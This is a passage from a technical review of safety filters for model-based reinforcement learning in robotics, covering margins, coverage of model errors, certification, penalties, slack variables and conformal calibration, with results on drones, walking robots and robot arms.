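Suppose a drone is 1 metre above its lowest permitted height, with ρ = 0.5 and m = 0.1. The predicted next height must then be at least 0.6 metres above the limit, so the real height is at least 0.5 metres above it even if the model overestimates by 0.1 metres.

Kushwaha and Biron prove that one step of the filter keeps h at or above ρh(sₜ) on two conditions:

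- The filter finds an action that fully meets the requirement.
- The model overestimates the next value of h by no more than m.

The proof is by subtraction, since the real value is at least ρh(sₜ) + m − m = ρh(sₜ). If the drone is already below the limit, the filter only requires it not to sink further.

The usual choice for m is the 95th percentile of the model's error on held-out data from the policy that made the recordings. If errors were independent, a margin that covers 95% of steps would cover all 100 steps of an episode only 0.6% of the time. But a large error matters only near the limit, so a drone that stays well above its minimum height can be safe even if the margin rarely covers the error.

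### Coverage after training

The margin covered 94% to 96% of errors on fresh episodes of the data-collecting policy, as intended, but often far fewer on trained policies. The first two columns of figures show coverage with the original data, and the last two show it with data from more varied actions.

| Task | Original data: median policy | Worst policy | Varied data: median policy | Worst policy |
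|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone in 2D, hovering | 72% | 3% | 96% | 18% |
| Drone in 2D, following a path | 54% | 18% | 88% | 39% |
| Drone in 3D, hovering | 80% | 10% | 96% | 85% |
| Drone in 3D, following a path | 31% | 15% | 93% | 78% |
| Walker | 23% | 7% | 64% | 29% |
| HalfCheetah | 18% | 0% | 53% | 2% |

The cause was that a trained policy had chosen the actions in the original data, with only a little random noise added, so the state determined about 97% of the variation in the actions. Regression can't separate the effect of an action from the effect of a state that always accompanies it.

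For example, suppose a car's speed v changes by a each second, and the recorded driver always brakes with a = −0.5v. The next speed is then always 0.5v. Both the correct model, v + a, and the wrong model, −a, fit these data perfectly. In the wrong model, pressing the accelerator slows the car down, so a filter that used it would accelerate to avoid a collision. The 3D drone's model had a similar fault. Its estimate of how one of the four motors affects vertical speed had the wrong sign, and its estimate for another motor was more than four times too large.

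Kushwaha and Biron checked this explanation by changing one thing at a time. Raising the noise from 0.02 to 0.3 reduced the 2D drone's errors in these estimates to 0.1%. Keeping the faulty model and recalculating the margin on a trained policy's own episodes also restored coverage, but the margin grew by a factor of 5 to 13. For the height limits, this larger margin used up much of the motors' available control. A larger margin therefore can't make up for a model that misjudges the effect of actions.

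The walking robots still had poor coverage with varied data, probably because the model doesn't capture contact with the ground. For these robots, the method also adjusts the margin during training, raising the margin after each error that exceeds it and lowering it slightly otherwise. Without this adjustment, the share of steps above the speed limit rose from 2.4% to 31.9% on Walker and from 0% to 72.3% on HalfCheetah.

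### A changed policy or a search for errors?

A filter can fail because the policy has moved to places where the model happens to be wrong, or because optimisation has steered the policy towards the model's errors, which is model exploitation in the sense used so far. The coverage results show the first kind of failure. Among policies for the 2D hovering task, coverage fell as actions moved away from those of the data-collecting policy, with a rank correlation of −0.90. The results do not show exploitation, because the policies trained in the true simulation and the Koopman model never supplied their reward. The coverage measure also counts errors in both directions, including those that make a filter too strict, whereas exploitation would mainly favour errors that let rewarding but unsafe actions through.

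A safety filter optimised in a learned model can itself exploit the model's errors. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) studies filters that learn from camera images. Their fallback policy takes the action with the safest predicted future, so it favours actions whose safety the model overestimates. In a simple driving task, the model had no data on cars entering one of the forbidden regions, and it predicted that a car driving into that region would jump to a safe place.

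They then tested a simulated robot arm that had to pull the middle block from a stack of three without toppling the top one. It failed in 41% of attempts without a filter and in 30% with an ordinary learned filter, which proposed unsafe actions because it overestimated the safety of unfamiliar ones. Treating highly uncertain predictions as failures lowered the rate to 20%, though the arm ran out of time more often, in 8% of attempts instead of 1%. Two methods that train the filter with a general penalty on optimistic values failed in 33% and 41% of attempts. These results fit the selection argument, but the test didn't separate errors that arose because optimisation selected for them from errors that would have arisen with any unfamiliar action.

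### Certifying the policy and filter together

Since the margin affects the policy's behaviour and the behaviour affects the errors, Kushwaha and Biron test the two together. Their procedure tries to certify that at most 5% of episodes are unsafe:

1. Freeze the policy and fix a list of margins in advance, here 8, 4, 2, 1, 0.5 and 0 times the original.
2. Run 300 fresh episodes with the largest margin.
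3. If at most 8 episodes are unsafe, run 300 new ones with the next margin. Otherwise stop.
4. Use the last margin that passed. If none did, issue no certificate.

If a margin's true risk is above 5%, it has less than a 5% chance of passing the test. The procedure can approve such a margin only if the first margin on the list with a risk above 5% passes, so its overall chance of error is also below 5%, however long the list is. The proof makes no assumptions about the model. But the certificate covers only the frozen policy in the test environment, from the test's starting states, and not safety during training.

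Of 80 policies trained with the filter, 68 received a certificate, and none of these was unsafe in more than 4% of 200 further episodes. The procedure also works for policies trained without a filter. Of 120 such policies, 78 passed on their own and 114 passed after a filter was added.

On the cart-and-pole tasks, every policy failed at the largest margin because no action could satisfy all the limits at once. All of them were certified with a second list of margins, which started from a smaller value. Because this second test followed a failed one, the chance of error for the two tests together is up to 10%.

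Certification substantially reduced the walking robots' returns. Without certified margins, Walker exceeded its speed limit on only 2.4% of steps, but these steps occurred across 80% of its episodes. Certified margins reduced unsafe episodes to 0.1% but also cut the return from 2,546 to 318, mostly because the robot moved slowly. HalfCheetah's return fell from 2,710 to 1,878.

### How the filter compared with penalties

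The next table compares the filter with a penalty at three weights and with an adjusted multiplier. Each cell gives the return, then the share of episodes (for Walker, the share of steps) that broke a limit the filter protects.

| Task | Filter | Penalty, 0.1 × weight | Penalty, original weight | Penalty, 10 × weight | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart and pole, balancing | 136, 0% | 138, 26% | 118, 6% | 135, 0% | 136, 4% |
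| Cart and pole, following a path | 136, 0% | 139, 56% | 136, 1% | 135, 0% | 137, 10% |
| Drone in 3D, following a path | 213, 0% | 205, 0% | 192, 0% | 75, 0% | 204, 0% |
| Walker | 2,540, 2.4% | 2,882, 0% | 2,697, 0% | 902, 0% | 2,835, 1.3% |

None of the three multiples of the penalty weight worked on every task. With the best multiple for each task, however, the penalty was at least as safe as the filter, and it earned a similar or higher return on every task except the 3D drone. The filter earned more there, but on 12.6% of steps the drone breached a limit that the filter didn't cover. When Kushwaha and Biron added a multiplier to cover those limits, the breaches disappeared, but the return fell to 204, the same as with the multiplier alone. They also acknowledge that the filter still needs tuning, though of its barriers and margins rather than a penalty weight.

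Action aliasing stalled four of the ten cart-and-pole runs. Those four ended with returns of 8 to 32, compared with about 136 for the other six. Penalizing the filter's corrections with a weight of 0.3 fixed all four, but with a weight of 1, one run recovered only partly.

In two navigation tasks, the filter covered every limit used to judge safety. In the first, a robot had to circle inside a square. The filtered policies were unsafe in none of their episodes, compared with 11% of episodes for the multiplier and 3% for the penalty. In the second, a robot had to run down a corridor and could avoid a wall only by turning before pushing. The filter checks only one step ahead, so it often acted too late. Filtered policies trained with the same algorithm as the baselines were unsafe in 26% of episodes, compared with 16% for the multiplier. The penalty was unsafe in only 6%, but its return was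 116 instead of 838.

With the filter, a drone 5% heavier than the model assumed broke the height limit in every 3D episode. The filter failed equally often when it used the benchmark's exact physical equations, because these also assumed the normal weight. The motors could vary their thrust by only 10% around the level needed to hover, and carrying the extra weight took half of that. Policies trained with a penalty failed in 65% to 73% of these episodes. When the certification episodes included heavier drones, the procedure set larger margins for the 3D drone, and the failure rate with the extra weight fell to between 0% and 16%.

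The paper replaces two earlier versions, and it lists the claims that Kushwaha and Biron withdrew after auditing their own work:

- They had reported no violations on the cart-and-pole task. A corrected evaluation of one of the original methods found violations on about 14% of steps.
- They had reported 96.8% fewer violations on a drone task. The benchmark had started some episodes outside the angle limit, and the path to follow broke the speed limit on 41% of its steps.
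- They had claimed formal safety at every step at no cost in performance. The guarantee depends on the two conditions above, and certification on the walking robots cost much of the return.
- They had claimed that the margin predicts how well a filter works. At a fixed margin, coverage ranged from 0.3% to 95% depending on the policy.
- Their theorems about whole episodes had assumed that a trained policy's errors resemble those in the calibration data.

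### How slack turns a constraint into a penalty

A filter has no solution to return if its limits conflict or if the motors are too weak to satisfy them. Engineers therefore often add *slack variables*, which let the filter miss a requirement at a price. For a proposed action u₀ and requirements aⱼ·u ≥ bⱼ, the Koopman filter minimises

‖u − u₀‖² + w Σⱼ ξⱼ, subject to aⱼ·u + ξⱼ ≥ bⱼ and ξⱼ ≥ 0

where ξⱼ is the slack on requirement j and w is its price. The cheapest slack is exactly the shortfall, so the filter in effect minimises

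‖u − u₀‖² + w Σⱼ max(0, bⱼ − aⱼ·u)

This is a soft penalty on violations. Like the exact penalties discussed earlier, it reproduces the hard constraint if w is large enough and some action meets every requirement.

Suppose the policy proposes u₀ = 0, the limit requires u ≥ 0.6, and the motor allows values up to 1. At w = 1, the filter outputs 0.5 and misses the requirement by 0.1. At any w of 1.2 or more, it outputs 0.6. But if the limit requires u ≥ 1.5, the filter misses by at least 0.5 however large w is, because it can't output more than 1.

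This penalty is safer than one subtracted from the reward. The filter weighs a violation only against the distance from the proposed action, so even a huge false reward can't outweigh the penalty as long as an allowed action exists. But the reward may draw the policy into states where no allowed action exists. In the corridor task, the filter used slack on 10.6% of steps. Enlarging the margin didn't help, because the robot couldn't meet the stricter requirement and the filter just used more slack.

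Designers can limit the damage by choosing which constraints may have slack. *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning-Augmented Model Predictive Control* (Li and Lee, 2026) describes a version that penalises limited violations of selected state limits but keeps the input limits and a wider set of state limits hard. Those wider state limits can still be impossible to meet.

### Tightening the limit

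If designers know how wrong the filter can be, they can keep the agent further from the limit. He, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning State-Action Control Barrier Functions for Model-Free Control under Constraints*, learn a function that scores the safety of each state and action directly, so the filter doesn't need to predict the next state. Suppose a valid barrier function is available and the learned score is wrong by at most ε at every state and action. Their theorem then tightens the original limit by

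2ρε/(1 − ρ)

and relaxes the filter's own threshold by (1 + ρ)ε/(1 − ρ). The relaxation is necessary because the learned score might otherwise wrongly reject every action.

Suppose a car must stay within 1 metre of the centre of its lane and ε is 2 centimetres. The tightened limit is 96 centimetres at ρ = 0.5 and 64 centimetres at ρ = 0.9. At ρ = 0.99 the formula subtracts almost 4 metres, so no position is permitted. The effect of each error is multiplied by ρ at each step, so errors build up when ρ is close to 1.

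The bound ε must hold everywhere, which is as demanding as the condition that MOPO places on its uncertainty estimate. He and colleagues suggest using existing verification tools to find it. When they learn the score by reinforcement learning, they offer no guarantee because the error may be unbounded.

### Inflating the predicted cost

An older defence applies the same caution to limits on average cost. *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Bastani and colleagues, 2021) presents CAP, which replaces each predicted cost c with c + κu, where u is an uncertainty estimate and κ its weight. The policy must keep the total of these inflated costs within the limit. If κu is large enough to cover the effect of the model's error everywhere, every policy that does so in the model also keeps its real costs within the limit. The proof adapts MOPO's, with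 costs in place of rewards. The guarantee does not cover the return, which the model can still overestimate.

For small problems, Ma and colleagues give a formula for u that holds with high probability. With 64 states, four actions and 95% confidence, it gives 0.89 for an action with 100 records, on a scale where 1 is the largest possible error. With 10,000 records it gives 0.09. They note that such a strict penalty may leave no permitted policy, so in practice they adjust κ from experience:

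κ ← max(0, κ + α(C − b))

Here C is the policy's cost in the real environment, b is the limit and α is a step size. Updating κ this way removes the guarantee, because κ rises only after a real violation.

In 100 random grid worlds, CAP's policies never broke the limit, and their returns were close to the best possible. Versions with a fixed κ did worse. On HalfCheetah with a speed limit, CAP broke the limit in fewer than 2 of 100 training episodes and reached a return of 1,456. A model-free multiplier method reached 1,437 after ten times as many steps, with 108 violations. On a racing task with camera images, where the car was never supposed to skid, CAP still violated this constraint in 93 of about 200 episodes.

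### Constraints that hold for a set of models

Another defence requires the constraint to hold under every model in a chosen set. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Under Model Mismatch* (Sun, He and colleagues, 2024) looks for the policy with the highest worst-case return among those that meet the cost limit under all of these models.

Each update first improves the policy's return under the worst model for reward, while keeping the policy close to the previous one. It then projects the policy onto those that meet the limit under the worst model for cost. These two models can differ, and both can change whenever the policy does. A multiplier is less reliable here because the duality gap may no longer be zero. Sun and colleagues prove bounds on the worst-case return and on any constraint violation at every update, including in problems with continuous states.

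The guarantee covers only the drones in the set, so if they are all of normal weight, it doesn't cover a heavier one. But if the set includes very different drones, there may be no policy that suits them all.

### Margins from calibration data

*Conformal prediction* sets a margin without assuming anything about the shape of the error distribution. With 99 calibration errors, the next error has at least a 95% chance of being no larger than the 95th smallest of them. This requires all 100 errors to be *exchangeable*, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. Learning breaks that assumption, because the margin changes the policy, which in turn changes the errors.

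*Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the margin causes the failure. A system must keep x at or above zero. The model predicts that x changes at the rate u, but the true rate is −(1 + x)u. The calibration policy always uses the same negative u, so x rises and every run is safe. With u = −0.1, runs of 10 seconds and starting points spread evenly between 0 and 1, the 95% margin is 0.63. At x = 0 the filter therefore requires u to be at least 0.63, which, according to the model, would move x away from the limit. But the model has the wrong sign, like the model of the drone's motor, so this u pushes x below zero, and a larger margin would do so faster.

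Their remedy is to change the policy in stages and collect new calibration data after each one. At each stage, they calculate how much the policy change could increase the error and add that amount to the margin. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) uses a similar rule, in which the extra margin is the largest change in the policy's actions multiplied by a sensitivity constant. If the constant is 2 and the largest change is 0.1, the margin grows by 0.2. The guarantee then depends on knowing how sensitive the system is.

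In *Conformal Policy Control*, Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) use data from a safe reference policy to decide how far a new policy may depart from it, given the level of risk the user will accept. Their guarantee requires a safe policy to start from, but not a correct model of the system.

A filter can also adjust its margin while the robot is running. The filter in Cao and Bansal's *When World Models Lie* (2026) compares each predicted state with the one the robot then observes. It judges the next action by the least safe state within a certain distance of the prediction, and it sets that distance from recent errors. In one test, a simulated car entered a slippery zone that made it travel 1.5 times as fast as in its training data. Disagreement within an ensemble of models stayed low until the car crashed, because all the models made the same wrong prediction. The observed prediction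 error rose immediately, and the new filter steered the car away in time.

On a real robot arm that had to throw a tomato into a bin, the method prevented twice as many failures as the best competing filter when the camera images arrived late. But it can react only after an error has appeared, and Cao and Bansal offer no formal guarantee of safety. Their theorem only limits how often the error exceeds the chosen distance. With the settings from their simulated arm, the error may exceed that distance on up to 47% of the steps in a 100-step episode. The theorem also assumes that new runs resemble the calibration runs, which may be false once the filter starts making corrections that the calibration data don't contain.
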